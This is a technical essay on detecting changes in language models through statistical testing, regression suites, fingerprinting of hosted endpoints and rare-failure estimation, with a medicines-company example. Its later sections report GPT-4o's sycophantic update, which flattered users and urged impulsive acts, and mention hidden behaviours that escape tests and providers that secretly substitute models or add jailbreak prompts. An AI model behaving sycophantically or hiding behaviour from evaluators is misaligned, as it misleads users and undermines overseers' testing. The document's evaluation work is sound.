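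MLPerf compares a measured score with a target without allowing for uncertainty, so it isn't an equivalence test. A system whose true accuracy is exactly at the limit will pass about half the time, whereas a non-inferiority test would pass it 5% of the time. The difference matters most on small tests. GPT-OSS answers each of the 30 AIME problems eight times, so the target of 82.92% means 199 right answers out of 240. If x is the chance of answering a given problem correctly and the average of x(1 − x) is 0.08, rerun noise alone has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. A system whose true accuracy is one point below the target would then pass nearly 30% of the time, and one whose true accuracy is a point above would fail just as often. MLCommons ran the model several times before setting the target, which makes the target more reliable but doesn't reduce the noise in an entrant's result.

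Four-bit systems can meet these targets. Miro Hodak, co-chair of the MLPerf working group, said that systems using much lower-precision formats still met them (AIwire, 2025), and AMD used a 4-bit format for its Llama 2 entry in a later round. Meeting the targets is good evidence about average accuracy but poor evidence about individual answers. The 4-bit build that changed 1,000 decisions in Blagojevich and Sunderland's study lost only 0.02 points of accuracy, so it would easily have met a rule like MLPerf's.

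The targets make speed comparisons fair, but copying them into a safety test would be a mistake, partly because they are relative. If a model refuses 99% of harmful requests, a target of 99% of that score would let its refusal rate fall to 98.01%. The share of harmful requests it answers could then almost double, from 1% to 1.99%.

### "Similarly safe" models in the EU Code

European rules for the most advanced models include a tolerance for safety but don't give a number for it. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how developers can show that they meet the safety obligations of the EU's AI Act. According to the European Commission, this part of the Code concerns only the few companies that provide the most advanced models, so the medicines company would probably never have to use it.

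A developer that signs the Code can treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model for a particular risk, such as help with biological weapons. The reference must either have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The developer must also know enough about it and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model then has to meet three conditions:

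1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the harm to come about.
2. On relevant lightweight benchmarks, all of its scores are lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error".
3. The developer knows of no difference, for example in the model's tendencies or safeguards, that could be expected to increase the risk materially.

A model that qualifies doesn't need testing by independent outside evaluators for that risk. If it qualifies for every risk, the developer can also skip the report that the Code otherwise requires from developers every six months for their most capable models.

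The benchmarks here measure dangerous abilities, so a higher score is worse, and the second condition is in effect a non-inferiority test. Its wording doesn't specify how to treat noise. Suppose a new model scores 0.4 points higher than the reference, with a standard error of 0.5. A developer could argue that the difference is within the margin of error and can be ignored. But under the Code, developers should also allow for measurement error with "a sufficiently wide safety margin", which suggests that uncertainty should count against the model. On that reading, the developer would have to show that an increase of 1.2 points, the upper end of the 90% interval, is harmless. The second reading is safer and fits the purpose of the rule better, since the first would make it easier to pass with an imprecise test.

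Some margin is unavoidable, because the condition covers *all* the scores. On ten independent benchmarks, an exact copy of the reference would score higher on about five by luck, and would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance of scoring no higher on any of them. A proper non-inferiority test on each benchmark solves this only if there is enough data. If an unchanged model has an 80% chance of passing each test, it has an 11% chance of passing all ten. Raising that to about 80% requires a 98% chance on each, which takes a little more than twice as much data.

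The third condition has to cover changes the benchmarks miss. A fine-tune may weaken refusals without changing what a model knows about biology. Its ability scores then won't rise, and the developer will know about the weaker refusals only if someone has measured them.

### When a changed model needs a new evaluation

The Code also covers when to test again. Developers choose "trigger points" for lighter tests, based for example on time, training compute or stage of development, and must justify their choice. They must do a full assessment when they have reasonable grounds to believe that the case for the model's safety no longer holds. Samwald and colleagues say that changes such as further training, new tools or more computing power per answer could provide such grounds. If developers made the change on purpose, they must finish the assessment before releasing the changed model.

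Developers' own early rules relied more on numbers. In its May 2024 safety framework, Google DeepMind aimed to run a new evaluation after every sixfold increase in effective compute (training compute, adjusted for better methods) and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements. Both companies have since revised these documents.

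An increase in compute is a sensible trigger for testing a model for new abilities, which tend to grow with compute, but a poor trigger for testing for changes in behaviour. Kaplan's fine-tune on 6,000 harmless medical questions used negligible compute compared with the model's original training, yet the refusal rate fell by 19 points. A rule based on a fourfold increase in compute would not have required anyone to test for this change. The Code covers this case because it mentions changes in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities. However, it doesn't define "materially" with a figure, and a developer can't know whether a tendency has changed materially without testing it.

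A short non-inferiority test after every change to the weights would close that gap. The medicines company could run its 500 harmful requests on each new fine-tune, using a tolerance set in advance, and order a full evaluation whenever the fine-tune doesn't pass. An unresolved result would count as a failure, so testing with too few requests would make a full evaluation more likely.

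## Regression testing and monitoring of successive versions

The medicines company will change its model many times. It may fine-tune the model, move it to a new inference engine, or install a security patch. Software engineers have long handled repeated changes with *regression testing*, in which they run the same tests after every change to confirm that whatever worked before still works.

### What carries over from ordinary software

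The simplest regression test compares a program's output with a stored answer. For example, a function that converts milligrams to micrograms should always turn 0.25 into 250. Scientific programs round their numbers, so their tests usually accept a result within a small tolerance, such as one part in a billion. Both kinds of test assume that a harmless change has little or no effect on the output, which isn't true of language models, because rounding alone can change an answer. Exact comparison therefore works for language models only when the server is deterministic and the patch shouldn't affect the output.

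Even ordinary software has *flaky tests*, which can pass or fail on the same code, perhaps because a network connection is sometimes slow. Engineers often rerun a flaky test until it passes. With a language model, this habit lets bad versions through. If a faulty version has a 10% chance of passing a test, an engineer who allows five attempts and accepts any pass will approve it 41% of the time. Reruns help only if the engineer decides in advance how many to do and counts every result.

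Engineers also set flaky tests aside, which is just as risky here. Wu and Xu ran one model in several 16-bit configurations and compared its top choice of next token on 500 prompts with that of a 32-bit reference. In five of the configurations, every change occurred among the 39 prompts where the top two tokens were nearly tied. An engineer who had removed those prompts as unstable would have detected none of these changes with the remaining 461.

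Other software-testing habits also work for language models, such as keeping the test set fixed and changing one thing at a time. Engineers add a test for every fault they repair, but with a language model, one safe answer doesn't show that the fault is gone. If the old version gave a dangerous answer one time in ten, they need 29 safe answers in a row, because an unchanged model would produce that run just under 5% of the time (0.9²⁹). They should also keep the original accepted version's results for comparison, since small approved changes can add up.

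### How climate scientists test for harmless changes

The closest precedent is a test for the Community Earth System Model, a program that simulates the atmosphere, oceans, land and ice. It gives identical output when run twice on the same machine with the same settings. But a new machine or compiler (the software that turns source code into machine instructions) rounds numbers differently, and the simulated weather soon diverges from the original. Scientists used to simulate about 400 years on the new machine and ask a senior colleague whether the climate looked the same. An older numerical test set limits on how fast a small disturbance could grow, but newer atmospheric code exceeded those limits within a few time steps.

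Baker, Hammerling and colleagues (2015), in *A new ensemble-based consistency test for the Community Earth System Model*, replaced the expert's judgement with a statistical procedure:

1. Run the accepted version 151 times for one simulated year each, changing only the starting temperatures, by random amounts of around 10⁻¹⁴.
2. Average each of 120 output variables over the globe and the year.
3. Combine the 120 averages into uncorrelated components and keep the first 50.
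4. Run the changed version three times and calculate the same components.
5. Fail the changed version if at least three components each lie more than two standard deviations from the ensemble's mean in at least two of the three runs.

The set of 151 runs, called an *ensemble*, is a large A/A comparison. The tiny disturbances grow into different weather within hours, but they shouldn't change the climate, so the spread between runs is the noise floor.

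The third step uses *principal component analysis*, which replaces the averages with weighted sums of them, called components, that are uncorrelated across the ensemble and ranked by how much they vary. This avoids counting the same change many times, since 52 of the 120 averages were highly correlated with others. It also detects odd combinations of values. *The ensemble consistency test* (Price-Broncucia, Baker and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a run with heavy rain and no cloud, which is abnormal even though each value might be normal by itself. The first two components explained about 38% of the variance, but Baker and colleagues kept 50 because a fault may show up in a combination that normally hardly varies.

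The pass rule looks elaborate, but a simpler one would be useless. If the test failed a version whenever any of the 50 components strayed in any of the three runs, it would fail an unchanged model 99.9% of the time. The actual false-alarm rate follows from two steps. A normally distributed component has a probability r of 0.0455 of lying more than two standard deviations from its mean, so the probability that it does so in at least two of three runs is

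p = 3r²(1 − r) + r³ ≈ 0.006

With N components, the probability that at least three do so is

false-alarm rate = 1 − Σₖ₌₀² C(N, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ

where C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k components from N. For 50 components, Hammerling, Baker and colleagues (2023), in *Contained Chaos*, calculate a rate of 0.35%. The measured rate was slightly higher, at 0.5%, partly because 151 runs give imperfect estimates of how much each component varies.

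### What the climate test caught

Baker and colleagues tried the test on changes they expected to be harmless, on changes they expected to alter the climate, and on some whose effect they didn't know:

| Change | Components outside the range | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Five harmless changes to the compiler or its settings | 0 to 2 | Pass |
| Ten altered climate settings, such as dust emissions | 9 to 45 | Fail |
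| Altered horizontal diffusion | 1 | Pass |
| Six set-ups on other machines | 0 or 1 | Pass |
| Three set-ups on other machines | 4 or 5 | Fail |
| A newer compiler with aggressive optimisation | 38 | Fail |
| New sea-ice code, with three compilers | 19 or 20 | Fail |

The newer compiler passed with ordinary optimisation, so the failure came from combining it with the aggressive setting. Tracing the fault through more than a million lines of code would have taken too long, so the team avoided that compiler. The sea-ice code was supposed to leave the climate unchanged. Its developers had noticed no problems when they tested it separately, but the failures led them to several errors. An early form of the test also exposed a fault in the cloud code that appeared on only one machine, which stored the bytes of each number in the opposite order from the others.

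The altered diffusion setting shows a blind spot. It mainly affects small-scale extremes such as heavy rain, which disappear in a global annual average.

The three failures on other machines are harder to interpret. Baker and colleagues ran the test seven more times on two of those machines and compared the results with ensembles built using other compilers. Some runs passed and others failed. The ensemble varies only the starting temperature, so it may leave out variation between machines that the scientists would accept. A company that measured restarts on one server and moved to another type of GPU would have the same difficulty interpreting a failure.

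Later versions of the test need much less computing. In *Nine time steps*, Milroy (2018) shortened each run from a simulated year to nine steps, or 4.5 simulated hours, which Hammerling and colleagues estimate takes about 70 times less computing. The short and long tests nearly always agree. Exceptions include an extreme change to how water drains from deep soil, which didn't affect the atmosphere within nine steps, and a new random number generator, which altered the clouds at first but not the annual average. The team now runs the short test by default and the long one when a failure is unexpected.

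The climate model's usable outputs also rose from 108 to 275, and Price-Broncucia and colleagues found that the test needed 130 components to represent them. Using that many components with the old limit of two standard deviations would raise the false-alarm rate above 4%. They widened the limit to 2.24 standard deviations and enlarged the ensemble to 1,800 runs. An evaluator who keeps adding behaviours to a test suite has to make the same kind of correction.

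Price-Broncucia and colleagues also applied the method to another atmospheric model. Changes of compiler, core count and order of operations failed the test at most 0.44% of the time, but a move to a new computer failed 88% of the time. The new computer multiplied and added in a single step, rounding once instead of twice. Switching that feature off reduced the failure rate to 0.1%. The test can establish only that two versions differ, so the failure doesn't show that the new computer was wrong. Rounding once is usually more accurate than rounding twice.

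### Using the same method on a language model

The medicines company could build an ensemble by restarting its baseline many times under different levels of traffic. Each run would give a score for every behaviour in the suite, such as accuracy, refusals and answer length. Price-Broncucia and colleagues ended up with about five to seven runs per output variable, so a suite with 20 scores might need 100 to 140 baseline runs. These runs would be expensive, but the company could reuse the ensemble for every patch until it accepts a new baseline.

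The analogy is weakest in how faults spread. In a climate model, clouds affect temperature and temperature affects wind, so a fault in one place soon disturbs many outputs. A language model can get worse at children's doses without changing its answers about anything else. If the company applied the climate rule to 20 unrelated scores, a fall in refusals would put only one outside its range, and the rule requires three. Combining unrelated scores into components wouldn't help, because it would spread the fall across many components, changing each only slightly.

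The climate test also suits only changes that are meant to keep results the same. When scientists add new physics, they expect a different climate and build a new ensemble. A fine-tune resembles new physics, because the company wants some of the model's answers to change. The climate test is therefore a good template for testing patches and engine upgrades, but a fine-tune needs separate tests of the behaviours that should stay the same.

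### Negative flips

A *negative flip* is a question that the old version answered correctly and the new one gets wrong. An update can cause negative flips and still raise accuracy if it fixes more answers than it breaks. Suppose the old version gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, all of them about drug interactions. The pharmacists know this and check every interaction answer, so no mistakes reach patients. The new version gets only 28 wrong, but 8 of them are about converting doses, which nobody checks. Accuracy has risen by two points, but eight mistakes now reach patients.

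Some negative flips happen by chance. The company's fine-tune lost 50 right answers, but a rerun of the unchanged baseline lost 48. Running each version several times separates lasting losses from chance ones. The company's free-text test has 200 questions that the baseline answers correctly half the time. If nothing has changed, one run of each version will produce about 50 negative flips on these questions. If the company instead runs each version five times and counts a loss only when the old version was right every time and the new one wrong every time, it should expect about 0.2 losses by chance (200/2¹⁰). This strict rule misses partial declines. A question that falls from always right to right 60% of the time has only a 1% chance of being wrong in all five runs. The company should use the strict rule to choose which answers to read, and a paired test on average scores to find weaker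 declines.

### Writing the rules down as a contract

A regression suite also needs rules for what happens when a test fails. The kernel contracts that Wu and Xu propose contain four kinds of clause:

| Kind of clause | What it covers | Example from their trial |
|---|---|---|
| Numerical | Differences in token scores and probabilities | Average KL divergence of at most 0.002 nats in every group of prompts |
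| Statistical | Differences in tokens, confidence or refusals | A changed top choice on at most 2% of all prompts |
| Runtime | Speed and memory | 95% of requests finished within 50 milliseconds |
| Observability | Records needed to check the other clauses | Token scores that repeat to within 0.000001 when the server replays a request |

The runtime clauses rule out configurations that pass the other tests by switching off batching but are then too slow to use. The observability clauses require a record of the software versions, hardware and request sizes, so engineers can trace a later fault.

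Each clause has a severity level that determines how the system responds to a breach. Of the seven configurations in the trial, one met every clause. Another was accurate enough but occasionally slow, so the system only logged the breach. Three needed a more precise configuration to handle some prompts, and two had to be replaced by the reference.

Wu and Xu recommend introducing any new weights, engine, number format or hardware in four stages. The candidate first answers a fixed set of prompts. It then receives copies of live requests, but users don't see its answers. After that it serves a small share of users, and finally all of them. The copied requests test the candidate under real batch sizes, which a fixed set of prompts can't reproduce.

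The trial contract has two weaknesses. First, its limits make no allowance for chance. One configuration breached a 15% limit on long prompts with 12 of 79, or 15.2%, and would have met it with one prompt fewer. The result would have been the same, because the configuration also failed clearly on nearly tied prompts, but a small group of prompts needs a confidence interval. Second, none of the clauses checks whether answers are correct. The medicines company could add a clause on negative flips. If the baseline gets a question about children's doses right in all five runs, the candidate may not get it wrong in all five.

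### Monitoring a model through its outputs

Customers of a hosted model can watch for changes by sending it the same prompts at regular intervals. Leshin, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity*, describe a monitor that works this way. It sends 800 short requests, repeating each prompt in a fixed set, and turns the first token of every answer into an embedding. The resulting collection is a *fingerprint*. For each prompt, the monitor compares a new fingerprint with a baseline one using the *energy distance*:

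energy distance = 2 × average distance between the fingerprints − average distance within the baseline − average distance within the new one

Suppose "Yes" and "No" are a distance of 1 apart. If the baseline starts with "Yes" half the time and the new fingerprint does so 70% of the time, the energy distance is (2 × 0.5) − 0.5 − 0.42 = 0.08. The monitor adds up the distances for all prompts, then shuffles the answers between the two fingerprints to get a p-value.

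To avoid false alarms from repeated checks, Leshin and colleagues accumulate evidence over successive fingerprints, much as the gambler does in Richter and colleagues' sequential test. One standard way to turn a p-value into a bet multiplies the gambler's money by 1/(2√p). A p-value of 0.25 leaves the money unchanged, and one of 0.04 multiplies it by 2.5. Four fingerprints in a row at 0.04 would turn £1 into £39, enough for an alarm at a threshold of £20, although none of them would be convincing alone. Multiplying the bets assumes that each comparison brings fresh evidence. If every comparison uses the same baseline fingerprint and that fingerprint was unusual by chance, all the comparisons will look suspicious, so the baseline should come from a larger sample.

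In trials on a local server, the monitor detected a new model family, a new version, a different engine and 8-bit quantisation on the next fingerprint. It took 18 fingerprints to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. With one fingerprint every four hours, that would be three days and 14,400 requests. The trials produced no false alarms, but they were too short to show how often one would occur over months of use.

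On live services, the results varied greatly between providers of the same model, Kimi K2. In November 2025, the version hosted by its developer, Moonshot, triggered no alarms, while nearly every fingerprint from another provider, DeepInfra, did. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different machines, in which case each fingerprint could reflect a different mixture of machines even if the model wasn't changing every few hours. Leshin and colleagues acknowledge that this makes a change hard to distinguish from constant instability. A customer could tell them apart by taking several fingerprints within an hour and measuring how much they differ. An alarm in December had a clearer cause, as the provider Parasail confirmed that it had moved to other hardware after a machine failed.

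A fingerprint can't show whether the service was right to begin with. If the model's weights are public, a customer can run a trusted copy and compare the service with that, as Gao and colleagues did in their audit of commercial endpoints. Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, do so with only one answer per prompt from the service:

1. Send 100 ordinary user prompts to the service once each, and draw 100 answers to every prompt from the trusted copy.
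2. Score each answer by how far down the trusted copy's list of likely tokens its words lie.
3. For each prompt, find where the service's score ranks among the trusted copy's 100 scores.
4. Test whether the 100 ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1.

The rank is

rank = (number of lower scores + U × number of equal scores) / 100

where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the service's answer scores above 62 of the trusted answers and equals 4, and U is 0.5, its rank is 0.64. A service running the same model should give ranks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 equally often. If its model chooses less likely words, the ranks bunch towards 1.

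Zhu and colleagues also considered a dishonest provider that sends only some requests to a cheaper model. The table gives the average detection rates of their test and Gao and colleagues' MMD test as the share of substituted requests rises from none to all. Both tests used 100 answers from the service.

| Substitute | Rank test | MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B at 4 bits | 39% | 21% |
| Llama 3.2 3B at 4 bits | 64% | 63% |
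| Mistral 7B at 4 bits | 59% | 50% |
| The same three models at 8 bits | 5–13% | 4–16% |
| Gemma or Mistral with a hidden jailbreak prompt | 86–90% | 75–82% |

With a false-alarm rate of 5%, the results at 8 bits are little better than chance. To detect an 8-bit build, a customer needs either access to token probabilities or far more answers.

As a control, Zhu and colleagues ran the same models on another type of GPU. The rank test flagged Gemma and Mistral about 6% of the time and Llama 9.4% of the time. Zhu and colleagues treat any detection rate below 50% as no difference, which is reasonable for a single audit. But a daily check on Llama would raise an alarm about every eleven days from a change of GPU alone, so the customer would need to accumulate evidence across checks or set a stricter threshold.

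The results of their check of live services also depended heavily on the measure used. MMD flagged one provider's Mistral every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. The provider's answers lacked a leading space, which shifted every character, so MMD counted whole answers as different. After the researchers restored the space, MMD's detection rate fell to 21%.

The rank test uses ordinary prompts and doesn't repeat them, so a dishonest provider should find it hard to recognise, although Zhu and colleagues didn't test this. A fixed set of repeated prompts is easier to spot. But the rank test requires public weights, so customers of a closed model have to compare the model with its own past behaviour instead.

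### How noise delayed the discovery of three faults

Providers can miss faults in their own services. In September 2025, Anthropic described three faults that had worsened some of Claude's answers during August and early September. The first sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. It affected 0.8% of that model's requests at first and, after a routine load-balancing change, 16% in the worst hour. The second occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should have been very unlikely, so Thai or Chinese characters appeared in English answers. The third involved a compiler bug that could make the software overlook the most probable token.

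Anthropic wrote that it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. A rough calculation shows how easily noise could hide the routing fault. Suppose a misrouted answer was 30 percentage points less likely to be correct. With 0.8% of requests affected, average accuracy would fall by 0.24 points. The medicines company needs about 6,000 questions to detect a 1.2-point change reliably. Detecting a change one fifth as large would take 25 times as many, or about 150,000. In the worst hour, accuracy would have fallen by 4.8 points, which 1,000 questions could detect. But someone would have had to run the test during that hour and send the questions through the same routing as customers' requests.

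Noise was only one cause of the delay. The faults overlapped, affected different models and platforms, and produced different symptoms, so users' complaints didn't suggest a single explanation. Claude also often recovered from isolated mistakes, which kept them from showing up in test scores. Among other remedies, Anthropic said it would run quality checks continuously on the systems that serve its users. A check for Thai characters in English answers would also have had a noise floor of almost zero, so a few cases would have been enough to raise an alarm.

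Finding the cause after an alarm can take longer than detecting the change. Hammerling and colleagues report that more than ten people spent several months tracing the climate model's failure on a new computer to the combined multiply-and-add step. Software engineers shorten such searches by *bisection*. If eight changes have gone live since the last good version, they test a version with only the first four, then halve the remaining candidates each time, and find the responsible change in three tests.

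With a language model, each of those tests can be wrong. If a test detects the fault 80% of the time, the chance that all three give the right answer can be as low as 51%. A detection rate of 95% raises that minimum to about 86%, so the company should run more questions at each step of the search than in routine monitoring.

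## Rare, narrow and gradual changes that average comparisons miss

A new version of a model can pass every test in a regression suite and still be worse than the old one. The harmful change may affect too few answers to noticeably move an average, or involve something that nobody measures. It may also build up over many updates, each within the suite's tolerance.

### Rare failures and the rule of three

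Suppose the medicines company's baseline recommends a tenfold overdose once in 10,000 answers, and its fine-tune does so once in 1,000. On a test of 1,000 questions, the increase lowers the expected score by 0.09 percentage points, far less than scores vary between reruns. The fine-tune also has a 37% chance of never making the mistake during the test.

A result of zero failures still sets a limit on the true rate. If a failure has probability p, the chance of seeing none in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

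(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If a model gives n answers and all are safe, the 95% upper limit on its failure rate is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended this rule to surgeons who reported more than 30 operations without complications. A thousand safe answers are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to 1 in 333, and excluding a rate of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 safe answers.

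The trials have to be independent, as Winkler, Smith and Fryback note in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*. Asking 300 questions 100 times each also gives 30,000 answers, but they provide little evidence about other questions. The bound applies to one version at a time, and comparing two versions takes far more data. To detect a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 2 in 10,000 four times out of five, the company would need about 235,000 answers from each version.

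A claim of zero failures is a warning sign when it rests on far fewer trials than users will generate. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, cite a figure of 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day. At that volume, a one-in-a-million failure would happen about 2,500 times daily.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, which exposed rare harmful answers by repeating each request 10,000 times, also offers a cheaper way to estimate such rates, called *importance sampling*. The researchers make an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed pattern to its internal activity, which makes harmful answers common. They sample from the copy and then correct for how much more often it gives each answer:

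estimated rate = (1/k) × Σᵢ hᵢ × p(answer i) / q(answer i)

A model's rate of harmful answers can be estimated by sampling from a copy that gives them more often. The method weights each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy, then divides the sum of these weights by the total number of answers. If 100 of the copy's 500 answers are harmful, and the original is on average 1/2,000 as likely as the copy to give them, the estimated rate is 0.2 × 1/2,000, or 1 in 10,000. The method matched estimates from ordinary sampling with one-tenth to one-twentieth as many answers. But it needs access to the model's internals, and it can give too low a figure if the copy rarely produces the kind of harm that the original does.

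Liu and colleagues' method works without the unsafe copy. It starts many answers at once and pauses them at intervals. At each pause, it drops some of the answers that seem likely to stay harmless and duplicates some that seem more likely to become harmful. Each surviving answer carries a weight, and the weights keep the estimate correct on average even if these guesses are poor, though poor guesses make it less precise.

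These methods estimate the risk for chosen prompts, and harmless rewording of a prompt can change that risk by several orders of magnitude. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) therefore extrapolates to prompts outside the test. It estimates the chance of a harmful answer for each of 1,000 prompts, measures how much higher that chance is for the riskiest 0.1% than for the riskiest 1%, and projects the trend to the riskiest prompt in 100,000. The forecasts can depend heavily on which prompts were in the test set.

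Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* proposes exaggerating the difference between two versions of a model so that behaviour an update made slightly more likely appears often enough to notice. This helps evaluators find a fault but doesn't show how often users will encounter it.

If someone has hidden a behaviour so that it appears only in circumstances the test doesn't include, all the test answers can stay within the noise floor, no matter how many the evaluator collects.

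### The GPT-4o update that tested well

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT. Three days later, it began withdrawing the update. The updated model was too *sycophantic*, meaning too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

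OpenAI had checked the update in several ways:

| Check before release | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests, including tests of behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the new version |
| Conversations with expert testers | Some felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the release process |

The trial measured whether users liked the model, and people tend to like a model that agrees with them, so a larger trial would have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong conclusion.

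Testing each change separately didn't reveal the problem either. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. An evaluator should therefore test the combined version as well as each part.

The testers' unease was a sign of trouble that no score explained. OpenAI released the update anyway because the user trial had gone well, and later called this the wrong decision. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a launch, even if the only evidence was people's impressions. It also planned to let volunteers try some updates early.

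Giving testers' impressions more weight is reasonable, but this is only one case in which they were right. OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar doubts about updates that turned out to be harmless. The medicines company could measure how often its own pharmacists raise false alarms by including A/A comparisons in its tests. It would give them pairs of unlabelled models, some containing the baseline and the candidate, and others containing two copies of the baseline. If the pharmacists called an identical copy "off" as often as the candidate, their unease about the candidate would be weak evidence.

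### Searching for changes nobody thought to measure

An evaluator can also use language models to look for differences between two versions of a model. Pope and colleagues group prompts by subject, then show one model 20 answers from each version in one group and have it describe how the versions differ. A second model tests the description on new prompts by rating from 0 to 100 how well each unlabelled answer fits the description of the first version. The description passes if these ratings separate the two versions after controlling the false discovery rate.

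Pope and colleagues first tested the method on differences they had created by instructing a Gemini model to answer as one of 36 kinds of person, such as a Hindu or someone who wants power. They compared it with the same model without the instruction. The method identified the assigned trait in every run, and on average the trait appeared in 65% of the prompt groups about other subjects. Opposition to LGBTQ rights appeared in only 10% of the groups, probably because the model tended not to adopt that role.

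The method also revealed side effects in models altered with other researchers' techniques. The model with ten edited facts often turned questions into questionnaires and was more likely to justify deception. The model trained to forget Harry Potter also left more blanks and gave vaguer answers when asked about real people.

Pope and colleagues don't report what the method finds when both samples come from the same model. In theory, a search with a 5% false discovery rate should report any difference in no more than about 5% of such comparisons. The company should check this on two sets of baseline answers, collected after separate restarts, before it trusts any description of its fine-tune.

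Finding nothing is weaker evidence, because the result depends on which model is the judge. For the edited model, an average of 29 descriptions per set of prompts passed when one Qwen model judged them, but only 14 passed with a Gemini model and 17 with a small GPT-5 model.

Whether a search finds a change also depends on the prompts. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two search methods on a model that other researchers had trained to assume that its user was a woman. Neither method found the assumption in answers to 1,000 prompts from real users. Few of those prompts were likely to elicit the assumption, and the model never stated it. A search might have caught GPT-4o's sycophancy, which showed in ordinary conversations, but only if it included prompts from people seeking approval or advice. The medicines company should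 add prompts from worried parents and from patients who want to stop their treatment.

### Small losses that add up

Suppose the company accepts accuracy losses of up to 1 point, and each of ten updates lowers accuracy by 0.5 points. With enough data, every update passes when compared with the previous version, but the tenth version is 5 points less accurate than the original. If the company compared each update with the original instead, the second update would be at the limit and have only a 5% chance of passing.

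Drug researchers call this *bio-creep*. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated it for software that diagnoses a disease. They scored each version on the share of ill people it identified and the share of healthy people it cleared. An update was acceptable if it was at most 0.05 worse on either measure and better on at least one. In one simulation, successive versions slowly got worse. In another, they improved and then alternately declined and recovered. The table shows the final score, which was about the same on both measures:

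| Each update compared with | Steady decline, starting at 0.79 | Improvement, then ups and downs, starting at 0.70 |
|---|---|---|
| The last approved version | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| The first version | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Every approved version | 0.78 | 0.80 |

The steady decline was possible because each new version was compared with the last approved one. Comparing it with the first version instead prevented the decline but did not protect later gains, because a score that had risen to 0.80 could fall to 0.75 and still beat the original.

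Comparing each proposed update with every approved version avoided both problems but delayed good updates. When every proposed update was a large improvement, the average score over the whole period was 0.75 under this rule, compared with 0.77 when updates had to match only the last approved version. The rule also failed when the ranking of versions changed over time, ending with a version that scored 0.63 when the original would have scored 0.77.

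A simpler arrangement is to compare each new version with both the previous version and a fixed baseline. The first comparison shows which update caused a sudden change, and the second shows how much has been lost in total. The company should renew the baseline only when a version is clearly better. If passing an equivalence test were enough, the baseline would drift along with the model. Another of Feng and colleagues' rules makes a version the new benchmark only after tests show that it is superior to the old one.

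The company also needs a new baseline measurement if the test changes, for example because doctors revise the recommended doses. It should then run both the old baseline version and the current version on the new questions, so that the change of test doesn't hide a decline in performance. If a provider has withdrawn the old version, the company can at least have its current grader mark that version's saved answers to the unchanged questions.

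Gradual decline often first appears as a run of small drops. If ten updates made no difference, and each comparison used fresh answers from both versions, all ten comparisons would show a drop only about one time in 1,000.

### Severity and size

The noise floor determines how large a change must be for a test to detect it, regardless of how much harm the change does. Kempf and colleagues found that a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice gave unethical or dangerous advice, a difference that appeared on only 3.4% of ordinary prompts. They also found that the share of answers containing a table rose from 0.7% to 13.9% in a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. The change in the Qwen model is the one that should stop a release, even though it is smaller.

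For dangerous behaviours, the company should look at individual answers as well as rates. Suppose each version gives 30,000 answers, and the baseline recommends no tenfold overdoses while the fine-tune recommends three. If both versions were equally likely to make this mistake, all three cases would come from the fine-tune one time in eight. The difference is far from statistically significant, but the company shouldn't release the fine-tune until it has investigated those three answers.

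One objection is that this rule would block almost every release, since any model will occasionally give a terrible answer. To address this, the company can ask both versions each of the three questions 1,000 times. If the fine-tune recommends the overdose 30 times on one question and the baseline does so twice, the fine-tune is clearly worse on that question. If both do so about 30 times, the baseline already had the fault, and the company has to repair the model it is using now.

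Measuring a separate noise floor for each sensitive group of prompts helps catch faults that are less rare. The company's free-text test has 500 questions, and single runs of two equally good versions typically differ by about 2 points. Suppose 40 of the questions concern children's doses, and the baseline answered all of them correctly in each of its five runs. The fine-tune then gets five of the 40 wrong. Its overall score falls by one point, well within the noise. But by the 3/n rule, the baseline's 200 correct answers imply an error rate of at most about 1.5% on these questions. At that rate, it would get five or more wrong in fewer than one run in 1,000.

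This works because the baseline is so consistent on children's doses. If its answers to these 40 questions varied as much as those to the rest of the test, single runs would typically differ by about 7 points, and the company could reliably detect only changes of about 20 points or more.

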